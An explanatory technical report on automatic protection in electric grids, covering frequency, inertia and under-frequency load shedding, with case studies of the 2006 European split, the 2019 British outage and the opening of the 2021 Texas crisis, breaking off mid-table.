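# When Automatic Actions Saved Power Grids and When They Spread the Blackout

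## Automatic protection in power grids and how to judge whether it helped

An electric power grid connects power stations to customers through lines, transformers and switches. The network stores almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When a large power station or an important line fails, the trouble can spread from one district to several countries within a minute or so. The first response comes almost entirely from automatic devices, which take a measurement and open a circuit breaker (a heavy-duty switch) when it crosses a limit, without anyone approving the action beforehand.

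Some of these actions have stopped a collapse. Others came too late to matter, and a few turned a local fault into a blackout for tens of millions of people. Researchers are now training controllers on simulated emergencies, hoping to replace rules that engineers write by hand. Huang (2023) objected in *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* that the existing rules do not adapt to changing conditions and take a long time to develop and update. Anyone deciding how much authority to give such a controller needs to know how the older devices behaved and how to tell a helpful action from a harmful one.

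### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Grids carry alternating current at a frequency of 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The heavy rotors in all the conventional power stations on a network turn in step with this frequency. If one station drops out, customers go on drawing the same power. The missing energy comes at first from the kinetic energy of the remaining rotors, as Bialek explained in *Why has it happened again?*, a lecture on the European disturbance of November 2006. The rotors slow down, the frequency falls, and the governors on the turbines respond by raising output. When there is a surplus of generation, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

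Because all the rotors turn together, frequency is very nearly the same everywhere on a network. An engineer in Lisbon can therefore judge the power balance of continental Europe by measuring the frequency at a wall socket.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire, differs from place to place and depends mostly on reactive power. Reactive power is the power that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid as magnetic and electric fields build up and collapse in motors, transformers and lines many times a second. It does no net work. A shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage, and a surplus raises it. Motors and transformers absorb it, while generators can usually either supply or absorb it. A long line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so one region can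 run short while its neighbour has plenty, and the shortage doesn't show up in the frequency.

### How fast the frequency falls

The resistance of the spinning machines to a change of speed is the grid's inertia. EirGrid's *RoCoF Alternative Solutions Project Phase 2 Report*, from the company that runs the Irish transmission grid, singled out the speed of the fall as a danger in itself, since a high rate of change of frequency can make a power system unstable. A short formula gives the rate in the first instant after a loss:

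rate of change of frequency = (power lost × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system rating)

The system rating is the combined capacity of the machines connected at the time, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which can be treated as gigawatts here. The inertia constant is how long, in seconds, the energy in the rotors could supply that full capacity by itself. The factor of 2 appears because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the stored energy.

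*Example A, a large grid.* A 50 Hz system with a rating of 100 GVA and an inertia constant of 5 seconds loses 5 GW of generation. Its frequency falls at (5 × 50) / (2 × 5 × 100) = 0.25 Hz per second. At that rate, it takes 4 seconds to fall by 1 Hz.

In Example B, a small grid with a rating of 25 GVA and an inertia constant of 2 seconds loses the same 5 GW. Frequency falls at (5 × 50) / (2 × 2 × 25) = 2.5 Hz per second, so a fall of 1 Hz takes 0.4 seconds.

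GHD's *System Rate of Change of Frequency*, a consultants' survey for the Australian market rule-maker, reported that Western Australia sets its safe limit at 0.25 Hz over any half-second, an average of 0.5 Hz per second. Grid A's rate is half that limit, and grid B's is five times the limit. Some European countries require, or plan to require, new power plants to stay connected through 2 Hz per second over half a second, according to vgbe (2022), an association of plant operators that disputed those figures. Grid B's rate is also above 2 Hz per second.

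A grid can change from something like A to something like B without losing any machines. If lines open and the network breaks into parts, each part has only its own rotors and may have a large power deficit. This is why *Project Inertia Phase 2* (2023), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calculated the initial rate of frequency change for many possible splits of the continental grid.

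The formula holds only for the first moment. Turbine governors soon add power, and motors draw less as they slow down, so the fall in frequency usually flattens out. The fall steepens if the disturbance knocks out more generators.

### The layers of defence, from fastest to slowest

Protective relays act first. Each relay guards one line, transformer or generator by measuring current or voltage there and opening a breaker if the readings indicate a fault. According to *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of*, an encyclopedia entry, engineers often require a response within a few milliseconds, which is too fast for a human to take part. NERC (2014), the North American body that writes reliability standards, also counts the sensors, the communication links and the station's direct-current supply as parts of a protection system, and a failure in any of them can disable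 the relay.

A special protection scheme, often called a remedial action scheme in American documents, detects a specific event and takes an action that engineers planned in advance. ENTSO-E's *Special Protection Schemes* (2012) listed a Belgian scheme that immediately disconnects a 1,000 MW generating unit when a particular line is lost. It also listed a central scheme that cuts off customers in Italy if certain lines between Switzerland and Italy fail, before the remaining lines overload. Such schemes can act quickly because they do not wait for frequency or voltage to deteriorate, and operators can arm them, or set how much they will disconnect, according to the day's conditions. However, they do not respond to events they were not designed for, and they carry out the planned action even if it no longer suits the state of the grid.

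Under-frequency load shedding works without identifying why the frequency fell. Relays across the country disconnect preset blocks of customers as the frequency falls past preset thresholds. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explained that this sacrifices some customers "in order to prevent a total collapse of the electric system". Continental Europe starts shedding at 49 Hz. Between 50 and 49 Hz, it relies on reserves. Generators raise their output, and pumped-storage plants that are consuming power switch to generating or disconnect.

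The table shows a plan that ENTSO-E's *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014) recommended after comparing fifteen candidate designs. The last two columns apply it to the worked examples, assuming the frequency keeps falling at its initial rate.

| Frequency threshold | Load disconnected at this step | Cumulative load disconnected | Grid A reaches it after | Grid B reaches it after |
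|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 5% | 5% | 4.0 s | 0.40 s |
| 48.9 Hz | 5% | 10% | 4.4 s | 0.44 s |
| 48.8 Hz | 5% | 15% | 4.8 s | 0.48 s |
| 48.7 Hz | 5% | 20% | 5.2 s | 0.52 s |
| 48.6 Hz | 5% | 25% | 5.6 s | 0.56 s |
| 48.5 Hz | 5% | 30% | 6.0 s | 0.60 s |
| 48.4 Hz | 5% | 35% | 6.4 s | 0.64 s |
| 48.3 Hz | 5% | 40% | 6.8 s | 0.68 s |
| 48.2 Hz | 5% | 45% | 7.2 s | 0.72 s |
| 48.1 Hz | 5% | 50% | 7.6 s | 0.76 s |

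Relays shed load in steps because they don't measure the size of the deficit. Each step disconnects a little load, and if the frequency keeps falling, the next step disconnects a little more. ENTSO-E simulated losses of generation from 1% to 60% of load and accepted a plan only if the frequency ended between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz without overshooting to 50.2 Hz. Plans that shed 20% of load in total could not restore the frequency after large losses, and plans with 12.5% steps overshot in every high-demand case. The best plans shed 40 to 50% of load in eight to ten equal steps, but their results fell from good to tolerable when the simulation included wind and solar plants that disconnect themselves at unfavourable frequencies.

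Stepwise correction works only if the breakers open before the frequency reaches the next threshold. ENTSO-E recommended that a relay and its breaker together take no more than 150 milliseconds, with an outer limit of 300. In grid A the frequency falls by less than 0.04 Hz in 150 milliseconds, so the first block of customers is disconnected before the frequency reaches the second threshold. If customers there are drawing 100 GW, that one block covers the whole loss.

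In Grid B, where customers draw 25 GW, the frequency passes three more thresholds in the 150 milliseconds between crossing 49.0 Hz and the first breaker opening. The four blocks triggered by then total 20% of load, which happens to match the 5 GW loss. If the equipment takes 300 milliseconds, at least eight relays pick up before any customer is disconnected, and the scheme sheds 40% of load to correct a 20% deficit. The frequency then rises sharply, and generators with over-frequency protection start to disconnect.

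European law fixes the outline of these plans and leaves the details to national operators. European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) set these minimum terms for the separate synchronous grids, meaning the areas within which all generators turn in step:

| Synchronous grid | First mandatory step | Last mandatory step (cumulative) | Minimum number of steps | Largest single step |
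|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 5% of load at 49.0 Hz | 45% at 48.0 Hz | 6 | 10% |
| Nordic countries | 5% at 48.7–48.8 Hz | 30% at 48.0 Hz | 2 | 15% |
| Great Britain | 5% at 48.8 Hz | 50% at 48.0 Hz | 4 | 10% |
| Ireland | 6% at 48.85 Hz | 60% at 48.5 Hz | 6 | 12% |

Texas, a 60 Hz grid, sheds its first block at 59.3 Hz. The regulation also directs operators not to add any deliberate delay to the relays. It permits faster shedding based on the rate of change of frequency, but only above the first mandatory threshold and only when frequency is falling faster than it would in the grid's reference incident. These limits exist because, as ENTSO-E warned, rate measurements react sharply to purely local faults and can disconnect customers unnecessarily.

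Under-voltage load shedding applies the same idea to voltage, usually to stop a feedback loop. When the voltage on the high-voltage grid falls, transformers with automatic tap changers restore the voltage on the customers' side. Demand recovers, the lines carry more current and absorb more reactive power, and the grid voltage falls further. Operators can block the tap changers, disconnect customers, or do both. The European Commission's regulation makes under-frequency shedding compulsory but under-voltage shedding optional, subject to each operator's security assessment.

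If frequency falls below the last load-shedding step, islanding schemes disconnect an area together with its own generation so that it can survive while the rest of the grid goes down. European generators must keep running down to 47.5 Hz, but their owners may disconnect them below that, which leaves little frequency margin for islanding. Some islanding schemes also detect loss of synchronism, when generators in two areas no longer turn in step, and separate the areas along a boundary that engineers chose beforehand.

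Operators are the slowest layer of protection. They can order generators up or down, ask neighbours for help and disconnect customers by hand. Under the European regulation, an operator who orders manual load shedding must explain the decision to the regulator within 30 days. Manual shedding works when a disturbance takes minutes, as in Texas in February 2021, when operators carried out most of the rescue. Grid A leaves them only four seconds before the first threshold. Huang set five seconds as the longest acceptable computing time for an automatic emergency controller, citing the September 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, where several failures came less than five seconds apart. An operator who has to notice an alarm, understand it and telephone someone is too slow for such a sequence.

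### Protecting a machine and protecting the grid

ENTSO-E's 2012 report distinguished automatic protections mainly by purpose. A protective relay is meant to save a particular piece of equipment, while load shedding and special protection schemes are meant to keep the power supply as a whole running. Both kinds of device can disconnect the same generator, but their aims can conflict.

Running a steam turbine well below its normal speed can damage the blades, so its owner fits a relay that disconnects it when the grid's frequency falls too low. This protects the turbine but worsens the generation shortage that lowered the frequency. Poorly chosen settings can make the shortage much worse. ENTSO-E's 2014 study modelled wind plants that disconnected at 49.5 Hz, half a hertz above the level at which the first customers would be cut off, so the grid lost generation when it needed more. In November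 2006 the western part of the continental European grid began with a deficit of 8.9 GW, and by Bialek's figures the falling frequency then caused another 10.7 GW of generation to disconnect.

When a relay opens an overloaded line, the current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Distance relays, which use voltage and current to estimate how far away a fault is, can respond to heavy load at low voltage as if it were a fault. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), a rule from the American federal energy regulator, required owners to set such relays by specific criteria.

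Relays should not simply wait longer before tripping, because clearing short circuits quickly protects the system as well as the line. A short circuit that stays on the grid can destroy equipment that takes months to replace. It also lowers the voltage over a wide area, which may push generators out of step.

Schemes that protect the system can also harm it. Many customers' feeders now carry embedded generation, such as rooftop solar panels, so a relay that cuts off a feeder removes that generation too. On a sunny day, this may provide almost no net relief. Shedding load also reduces the flow on the lines, which then produce more reactive power and raise the voltage. Load shedding, the standard remedy for low frequency, therefore makes matters worse in a grid where the voltage is already too high. The European regulation calls for operators to minimise the generation they lose through shedding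 and to limit the risk of unsafe voltages. Where a distribution company cannot meet those two conditions, the regulation bases the choice on a joint cost-benefit analysis.

Engineers sort relay errors into two kinds, failing to act when action is necessary and acting when it is not. Making a relay more sensitive reduces failures to act but increases unnecessary actions. ENTSO-E recommended limiting the damage that special protection schemes can do when they malfunction. If a scheme acts without a triggering event, the result should be no worse than the loss of a single grid element, which operators must be able to withstand at any time (the N-1 rule). If it responds wrongly to the event it was meant for, the result should be no worse than the rare multiple failures for which planners also prepare.

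### Judging whether an action helped

After a blackout, investigators commonly report whether each relay operated correctly, meaning according to its settings. But a relay can follow its settings exactly and still shift the overload to the next line. Judging whether its action helped requires comparing what happened with what the grid would have done if the relay had not acted.

An action counts as a rescue if it halted the decline and more customers would have lost supply without it. A scheme that sheds twice as much load as necessary has still rescued the grid, though it disconnected some customers needlessly. If the device acted and the grid still collapsed to about the same extent as it would have otherwise, the action counts as a failure to rescue. An action counts as a worsening if it left more customers without power, or brought the collapse on sooner, than doing nothing would have.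 Each action is judged separately, because one disturbance can include generators that disconnected too early, load shedding that made up for the lost generation, and an island that failed an hour later.

Comparing an automatic action with doing nothing sets a deliberately low standard, because almost any scheme looks poor beside a perfect one designed after the event. For equipment protection, a fair comparison also has to include the damage that doing nothing would have caused, such as a transformer burning out because its relay did not open.

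Nobody can observe how the grid would have behaved without the automatic action, so the strength of each verdict depends on who worked it out and how. Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough. Suppose a 50 Hz grid is suddenly short of 10% of the power its customers are drawing, and its reserves cover only 1%. ENTSO-E assumed that demand falls by about 2% for each hertz the frequency drops, chiefly because motors slow down. To close the remaining 9% gap, the frequency would have to fall by 4.5 Hz, to 45.5 Hz. Generators may disconnect below 47.5 Hz, so the grid would collapse without load shedding.

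Official inquiries can go further by collecting recordings from many substations and ordering the actions to within fractions of a second. This often shows that one trip followed another, but investigators need a simulation to judge whether the second would have happened without the first. ENTSO-E's engineers called their model of the 2006 disturbance "adequate and realistic" because it closely tracked the recorded frequency, but it treats the whole area as a single point with one frequency and leaves out voltage and individual lines. The same report cautioned that adding detail would not necessarily help, because local voltage problems, false trips and splits are hard to reproduce, and a detailed model can give less consistent results than a simple one when engineers are unsure of the grid's exact configuration at the time. Simulations are therefore more reliable for judging load shedding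 after a simple loss of generation than for judging a collapse that spread through voltage problems and line trips.

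## Europe 2006 and Great Britain 2019: load shedding that stopped the fall

Under-frequency load shedding stopped the fall in frequency in western Europe on 4 November 2006 and in Great Britain on 9 August 2019. The relays cut off more than 15 million households in Europe and 1.1 million customers in Great Britain. Both times, embedded generators disconnected automatically, which increased the shortage that the relays had to cover. It is more certain for one event than for the other that the grid would have collapsed without load shedding.

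### How the continental grid split

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German transmission operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380-kilovolt line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. The line's power shifted to lines further south. UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, from the association of continental operators that preceded ENTSO-E, found that E.ON Netz had brought the switching forward by three hours and told its neighbours late. Its staff had also judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid could withstand the loss of one more line.

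The judgement was wrong. A heavily loaded line ran from Landesbergen, on E.ON Netz's grid, to Wehrendorf, on neighbouring RWE's grid. The relay at Landesbergen was set to open the line at 3,000 amperes and the one at Wehrendorf at 2,100, but E.ON Netz's staff did not take the lower setting into account. At 22:10:11 they joined two busbars (the conductors that link lines inside a substation) at Landesbergen, expecting to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. In the investigators' simulation, it rose by 67 amperes instead. Two seconds later the Wehrendorf relay opened the line.

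Over the next 15 seconds the overload moved south through Germany as relays opened lines one after another. By 22:10:28 the generators on either side of the broken corridor had lost synchronism, and distance relays opened the remaining links through Austria, Hungary and Croatia. The early trips spread the overload, but UCTE credited the speed of the final separation with sparing equipment from severe mechanical forces.

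The continent now consisted of three grids with very different balances. UCTE's estimates were:

| Area | Generation just before the split | Imbalance after the split | Extreme frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (Portugal to western Germany, Italy and Slovenia) | 182.7 GW | Deficit of 8.9 GW | About 49.0 Hz |
| North-east (eastern Germany, Poland, Czech Republic and others) | 62.3 GW | Surplus of more than 10 GW | About 51.4 Hz |
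| South-east (the Balkans and Greece) | 29.1 GW | Deficit of 0.8 GW | About 49.7 Hz |

The south-eastern area needed no load shedding. Its reserves and the normal late-evening drop in demand restored the balance.

### The rescue in the west

Frequency in the western area fell at a peak rate of 0.12 to 0.15 Hz per second, roughly half the rate of Grid A in the earlier worked example. The generators' automatic reserve was about 2 GW, less than a quarter of the missing imports. Continental operators had sized that reserve for a sudden loss of 3 GW across the whole undivided grid.

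Most national plans next disconnected pumped-storage plants, at around 49.5 Hz. Few plants were pumping so soon after ten in the evening, and none were pumping in France, so this removed only 1.6 GW of consumption. Near 49 Hz, relays took less than a second to cut off customers using about 16 GW. The frequency stopped falling at 22:10:39, 11 seconds after the split.

Recovery took longer. The frequency climbed to 49.2 Hz, then slipped by about 0.2 Hz as the reserves ran out, and operators disconnected another 0.7 GW of customers by hand. They also started 16.8 GW of additional generation, mostly hydroelectric, out of 18.5 GW declared available. By about 22:25 the frequency was back near 50 Hz. According to *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, the west was fully restored at 23:45, just over an hour and a half after the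 split.

The relays shed enough load in total, but their contributions were very uneven. The table compares the share of load that each plan assigned to thresholds at or above 49.0 Hz with the share that UCTE recorded as shed, which includes pumps.

| Country or operator | Planned by 49.0 Hz | Recorded | Customers cut off automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 34% | 19% | 1,101 MW |
| Belgium | 30% | 8% | 800 MW |
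| France | 20% | 12% | 6,460 MW |
| Spain | 15% | 10% | 2,107 MW |
| Netherlands | 15% | 3% | 340 MW |
| RWE (Germany) | 10–15% | 13% | 2,000 MW |
| Italy | 3% | 8% | 2,249 MW |
| Switzerland | None | 0.1% | 7 MW |

UCTE described the total as in line with the declared plans, while ERGEG called the national figures inconsistent with them, citing Belgium. The table supports ERGEG. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the frequency bottomed out almost exactly at the threshold. Spain recorded a minimum of 48.95 Hz, and the Dutch operator reported that its grid never reached 49 Hz. Frequency relays had tolerances of 0.005 to 0.15 Hz, so some opened their breakers and others with the same setting did not. UCTE also acknowledged some faulty equipment. ERGEG suspected that the totals also included customers whose own protection had disconnected them, outside any plan.

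The grid recovered despite this uneven shedding, which probably spared some customers. If France had shed its full 20%, the frequency would have recovered faster, but France would have cut off nearly 11 GW of load instead of 6.5 GW. A plan that depends on small relay errors is still a poor one, because the same errors would delay urgently needed shedding if the frequency fell more steeply.

### What worked against the rescue

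The lost imports account for only about half of the load that the relays shed. As the frequency fell, small power plants across the western area disconnected themselves. Bialek's figure of 10.7 GW for this loss matches UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, and the final report raised it to 10.9 GW for the period from 22:10 to 23:00. ERGEG's balance for the moment when the fall stopped shows how the pieces fitted together:

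- lost imports: 9 GW
- lost generation: 10 GW
- customers and pumps disconnected: 16 GW
- extra output from generators' reserves, plus the natural drop in demand at low frequency: 3 GW

The two losses total 19 GW, and so do the two remedies. UCTE attributed about 9 GW of the load shedding to the split and the rest to the generators that had tripped. By that estimate, nearly half of the customers who lost supply did so because power plants had disconnected while the grid was short of power.

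Wind farms accounted for 4.9 GW of the lost generation, which was about three-quarters of all the wind power running in the west. The text of the final report still gives the share as 60%, which fits the interim report's lower count. Much of the rest came from combined-heat-and-power plants, which supply heat to factories or buildings as well as electricity. About 30% of those in operation tripped. The only large plant on the transmission grid to trip was a thermal unit of about 700 MW in Spain.

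Connection rules explain the difference. Large plants had to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, while wind farms and combined-heat-and-power plants on the distribution networks usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. This was reasonable when such plants were few, since distribution companies had good reasons to want them disconnected during a disturbance. By 2006 there were enough of them to affect the whole continental grid, and many would trip before load shedding began. Transmission operators mostly had no live data on these plants and could neither see the loss nor prevent it.

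Slower automatic controls also caused problems. Each operator runs a controller that adjusts power plants over several minutes to correct the frequency and keep exchanges with neighbouring countries on schedule. After a split, the schedule no longer matches the grid, so a controller that still follows it can adjust generation in the wrong direction. ERGEG found that these controllers increased the imbalance where operators had not switched them to regulate frequency alone. The Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, suggested the switch to several operators only at 22:32, after the frequency had recovered.

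Distribution companies in some countries reconnected customers while the frequency was still well below 50 Hz, without asking their transmission operators. Some national rules allowed this as soon as the frequency rose above the first shedding threshold. UCTE concluded that these reconnections created new imbalances, prolonged the recovery and could have endangered the grid.

The disturbance also crossed the Strait of Gibraltar. A relay in Morocco opened the link with Spain at 49.5 Hz, which relieved the western area of a 490 MW export but left Morocco short of power. Algeria and Tunisia made up part of the loss until another relay cut Morocco off from Algeria, and Morocco then shed 300 to 350 MW of its own customers. The separation left Algeria and Tunisia with a surplus, which pushed the flow on a line between them above 150 MW. A special protection scheme then disconnected 31 MW of Tunisian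 customers, even though the grid's frequency was slightly high.

### Wind farms in the north-east

The north-eastern area had a surplus equal to about 17% of its generation, and its frequency rose to about 51.4 Hz. Governors reduced the output of conventional plants, but only about 0.7 GW of reserve was available. Wind farms with a total output of 6.2 GW disconnected automatically because the frequency was too high, and UCTE credited them with the crucial role in bringing it down to about 50.3 Hz. These disconnections removed most of the surplus, although automatic disconnection of wind farms had deepened the shortage in the west. The protection was not designed to produce either effect and responded only to conditions at each wind farm's terminals.

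Within minutes the same wind farms began to reconnect. Their controls restarted them without instruction from an operator once voltage and frequency were back within an acceptable range. The area still had too much power, and the returning wind generation exceeded the reductions at other plants. From 22:13 the frequency climbed again, reaching 50.45 Hz at 22:28.

Uneven power flows were a greater danger than the frequency. Many thermal plants in eastern Germany were already running near their minimum output because the evening was windy, so they could not reduce it enough to offset the returning wind power. Plants in Poland and the Czech Republic reduced their output instead, and power flowed eastwards across the borders to replace it. Around 22:20 operators had to switch off a transformer at Krajnik, in north-western Poland, that was carrying 147% of its rating. By 22:35 cross-border flows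 exceeded what operators would accept even in an emergency. One Polish line reached 120% of its limit and a Czech line 140%.

UCTE described this as a real danger of a further split. As a stopgap, operators raised generation in south-western Poland, started pumps, cut thermal output in eastern Germany and adjusted transformers. The overloads eased properly only after the north-eastern and western areas were reconnected. Reconnecting them was also difficult, partly because of the high frequency in the north-east. Several lines that operators closed tripped again within seconds, in some cases with a frequency difference of about 0.3 Hz between the two sides. The first lasting connection came at 22:47, on a shorter line and with a difference of about 0.18 Hz.

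No further split occurred, so the reconnecting wind farms did not cause a blackout. But they kept the area under severe strain for nearly half an hour after its frequency had first settled, and human operators had to counteract the reconnections. UCTE recommended that generators on distribution networks, including existing ones, should meet the same requirements during frequency and voltage disturbances as those on the transmission grid. It also recommended that operators should receive live data from generators on distribution networks.

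### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Great Britain's grid is much smaller than the continental one, runs at its own frequency, and exchanges power with the continent only over direct-current cables. On the afternoon of Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line between Eaton Socon and Wymondley, north of London. According to *Great Britain power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2023), by the industry's trade association, Energy UK, the protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. National Grid ESO (2020), which then operated the system, reported that the line returned to service after about 20 seconds. The disturbance from a lightning strike normally ends at that point.

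The losses that followed came in roughly this order:

| What disconnected or reduced its output | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded generators with vector shift protection | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford gas power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Embedded generators with rate-of-change protection | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
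| Remaining units at Little Barford | 397 MW | 1,878 MW |
| Embedded generators lost around the time of load shedding | About 550 MW | About 2,430 MW |

The first four figures come from National Grid ESO's technical report. The fifth is Little Barford's total loss of 641 MW, as given in *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary by the consultancy TNEI, minus the loss from the station's steam turbine. The last two rows overlap in time because one of the Little Barford units tripped nine seconds after load shedding began.

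Two of these losses surprised the operator, National Grid ESO. Hornsea's output fell from 799 MW to 62 MW almost at once, and the steam turbine at Little Barford disconnected automatically because its speed sensors gave different readings. The operator regarded the loss of the first 150 MW of embedded generation as a normal consequence of lightning on a transmission line.

Loss-of-mains protection tripped the embedded generators. If a fault separates a small part of the network from the main grid, a solar farm or diesel generator there might keep supplying it, which could endanger repair crews and damage equipment. The protection is meant to detect this separation and disconnect the generator. One method detects a vector shift, a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave, and another detects a high rate of change of frequency. But a short circuit on a transmission line can also shift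 the voltage wave, and the sudden loss of a large power station makes the frequency change quickly everywhere. On 9 August, the protection disconnected generators that had not lost their connection to the main grid.

The operator was holding about 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. Hornsea and the steam turbine together took away 981 MW, just within that reserve. When the embedded generators on vector shift protection disconnected, the loss exceeded the reserve, and when those on rate-of-change protection disconnected, it reached almost one and a half times the reserve. Even if the embedded generators had stayed connected, the reserve might have proved too small, because the other Little Barford units also failed and brought the loss at the two large plants alone to 1,378 MW. But the grid would have had more time, and frequency would have fallen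 less.

At 16:53:49 the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, the first threshold in the British plan, and the relays carried out the first stage of load shedding. *What happened on August 9th*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, reports that 1.1 million customers were cut off. According to the timeline in Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries and the blackout*, the frequency was back at 50 Hz at 16:57:15, after operators brought in a further 1,240 MW. The operators told distribution companies to start restoring supply at 17:06, and the last company reported completion at 17:37.

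### Why shedding a feeder can give so little relief

The first stage of load shedding in Great Britain should disconnect about 5% of load. The energy regulator, Ofgem, counted 892 MW of net demand disconnected, according to *The role of distributed generation in the UK blackout*, an article by Net Zero Watch, a campaign group critical of British renewable energy policy. Energy-Storage.news gave 931 MW. Demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW, because generation lost at the same moment offset the other 550 MW or so of Ofgem's figure.

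A shedding relay disconnects a whole feeder, including its customers and any solar panels. Suppose the customers on a feeder are using 10 MW and its solar panels are producing 6 MW. The feeder draws only 4 MW from the rest of the grid, so disconnecting it provides 4 MW of relief, although customers who were using 10 MW lose their supply. If the panels are producing 12 MW, the feeder is sending 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse. The relay responds to frequency regardless of which way power is flowing.

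This effect probably explains part of the British shortfall. The 892 MW disconnected would be 5% of a demand just under 18 GW, and demand on a summer weekday afternoon in Great Britain is normally well above that. The net amount disconnected was therefore probably already below the planned 5%, as one would expect if generators were running on the feeders.

It does not easily explain the other 550 MW. If 892 MW was the net demand, as Ofgem described it, then the output of generators on the shed feeders had already been subtracted. Ofgem asked for the cause to be better understood. In a passage quoted by Net Zero Watch, Britain's Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C), which brings together government, the regulator and the industry, left open whether the generators had been disconnected with the shed feeders or had tripped "via another unidentified mechanism". Engineers can deal with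 generation on feeders by choosing which feeders to shed, preferably with measurements of their current flow, but generators that trip at low frequency for some other reason need new settings or new equipment, wherever they are.

Current±'s *National Grid ESO suggests security standards review in final blackout report* listed among the operator's proposals a possible review of the timetable for an existing programme to change loss-of-mains settings. The weakness in these settings was known before the lightning strike, and UCTE had drawn a similar lesson about small generators twelve years earlier, although from plants that tripped because the frequency was low.

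### The trains that did not restart

The supply returned in under an hour, but E3C's *GB Power System* (2019), the committee's interim report, recorded major rail delays that lasted into Sunday 11 August. The usual explanation is that protective software shut down a class of electric trains run by Govia Thameslink Railway, which serves London and the surrounding region, when the supply frequency dropped, and that on some trains the software then locked, so drivers could not restart them and had to wait for a technician. National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) include a technical report from the train company.

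If that explanation is right, load shedding did not strand the passengers, because the trains would have stopped at the low frequency even if no relay had opened a feeder. The trains' protection had the same flaw as that of the small power plants in 2006. Its designers had chosen a limit to suit the equipment and had not allowed for a grid that might pass that limit and recover within minutes. The stopped trains would have reduced demand slightly, which helped the frequency, but they blocked tracks and kept the disruption going long after the electrical emergency was over.

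### Would the grids have collapsed without load shedding?

UCTE concluded that automatic countermeasures and later manual action had prevented a Europe-wide blackout. It represented the companies whose grids had failed, so it had an interest in judging their defences favourably. ERGEG had no such interest and criticised the operators severely, but it also thought that parts of the grid had come close to a worse blackout. ERGEG relied on the operators' data without auditing it. Neither inquiry published a simulation of the western area without load shedding.

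A rough calculation supports them for the west. ERGEG's balance gives a loss of 19 GW. Subtracting 2 GW of reserves and 1.6 GW of pumps leaves a gap of about 15.4 GW. Western demand was about 190 GW. If it fell by 2% for each hertz of decline in frequency, as ENTSO-E assumed in its later planning study, each hertz would have cut demand by 3.8 GW. Closing the gap would have taken a drop of about 4 Hz, to 46 Hz, well below the 47.5 Hz limit for large power stations. Stations would have disconnected before then, making the frequency fall further. Even if demand had fallen by 3% for each hertz, the frequency would have settled at about 47.3 Hz, still below the limit.

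This result depends heavily on the embedded generators. If none of them had tripped, the same calculation would give a gap of about 5.3 GW and a frequency of about 48.6 Hz, which large power stations are required to survive. The split alone would probably not have brought down the western grid, but the split and the tripping of small plants together almost certainly would have without load shedding. The evidence does not support calling the averted collapse "Europe-wide", because the other two areas were already separate when the western frequency fell. A western collapse could not have lowered their frequency, although it would have left them without a neighbour to help with the overloads in Poland and the Czech Republic.

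The British case is less clear. UKERC's early commentary, *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019*, suggested that, since the frequency was falling, load shedding could be said to have saved the system from complete collapse. Whether it did depends largely on the unexplained 550 MW.

One possibility is that those generators disconnected only because relays had opened their feeders. In that case they would have stayed on without load shedding, and the total loss would have been 1,878 MW. Full delivery of the 1,000 MW reserve would have left a gap of 878 MW. By the same 2% rule, demand is about 5% lower than normal at 47.5 Hz, so any grid with more than about 18 GW of demand could absorb this gap without its frequency falling that far. With 28 GW of demand, a plausible figure for a summer weekday, the frequency would settle at about 48.4 Hz. Operators were bringing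 in more than 1,200 MW within minutes, so the grid might well have recovered without cutting off anyone.

If the 550 MW instead tripped because of the low frequency, the gap would have been about 1,430 MW even without load shedding. The grid would then have settled at roughly 47.5 Hz, the edge of the range in which large plants must stay connected, and any further trip or shortfall in the reserve would probably have brought it down. Both estimates assume that the reserve performed fully and that no other generators disconnected, which is optimistic given what had already happened that afternoon. National Grid ESO's appendices include a simulation of the event. Running such a model without load shedding would be a better test than this arithmetic, but the modeller would still have to assume a cause for the missing 550 MW, because the result depends on it.

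## Texas 2021: a rescue carried out mostly by operators

Under-frequency relays disconnected less than 300 MW of customers in the early hours of 15 February 2021, though some accounts of the Texas blackout credit them with saving the grid. Operators ordered more than thirty times as much load to be disconnected in 40 minutes, and the frequency stopped falling a few thousandths of a hertz above the first load-shedding threshold.

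The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a 60 Hz grid that covers most of the state and, like Great Britain's, connects to its neighbours only through direct-current links. That night, extreme cold drove up demand while frozen equipment and fuel shortages shut down power plants. According to the federal inquiry report, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages.

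### From the first order to recovery

At 01:18 ERCOT's reserves fell below 1,430 MW, the level at which its rules call for the highest stage of emergency. Two minutes later it began ordering utilities to disconnect customers. The federal inquiry's chronology gives this sequence:

| Time | Frequency | ERCOT's order | Total ordered |
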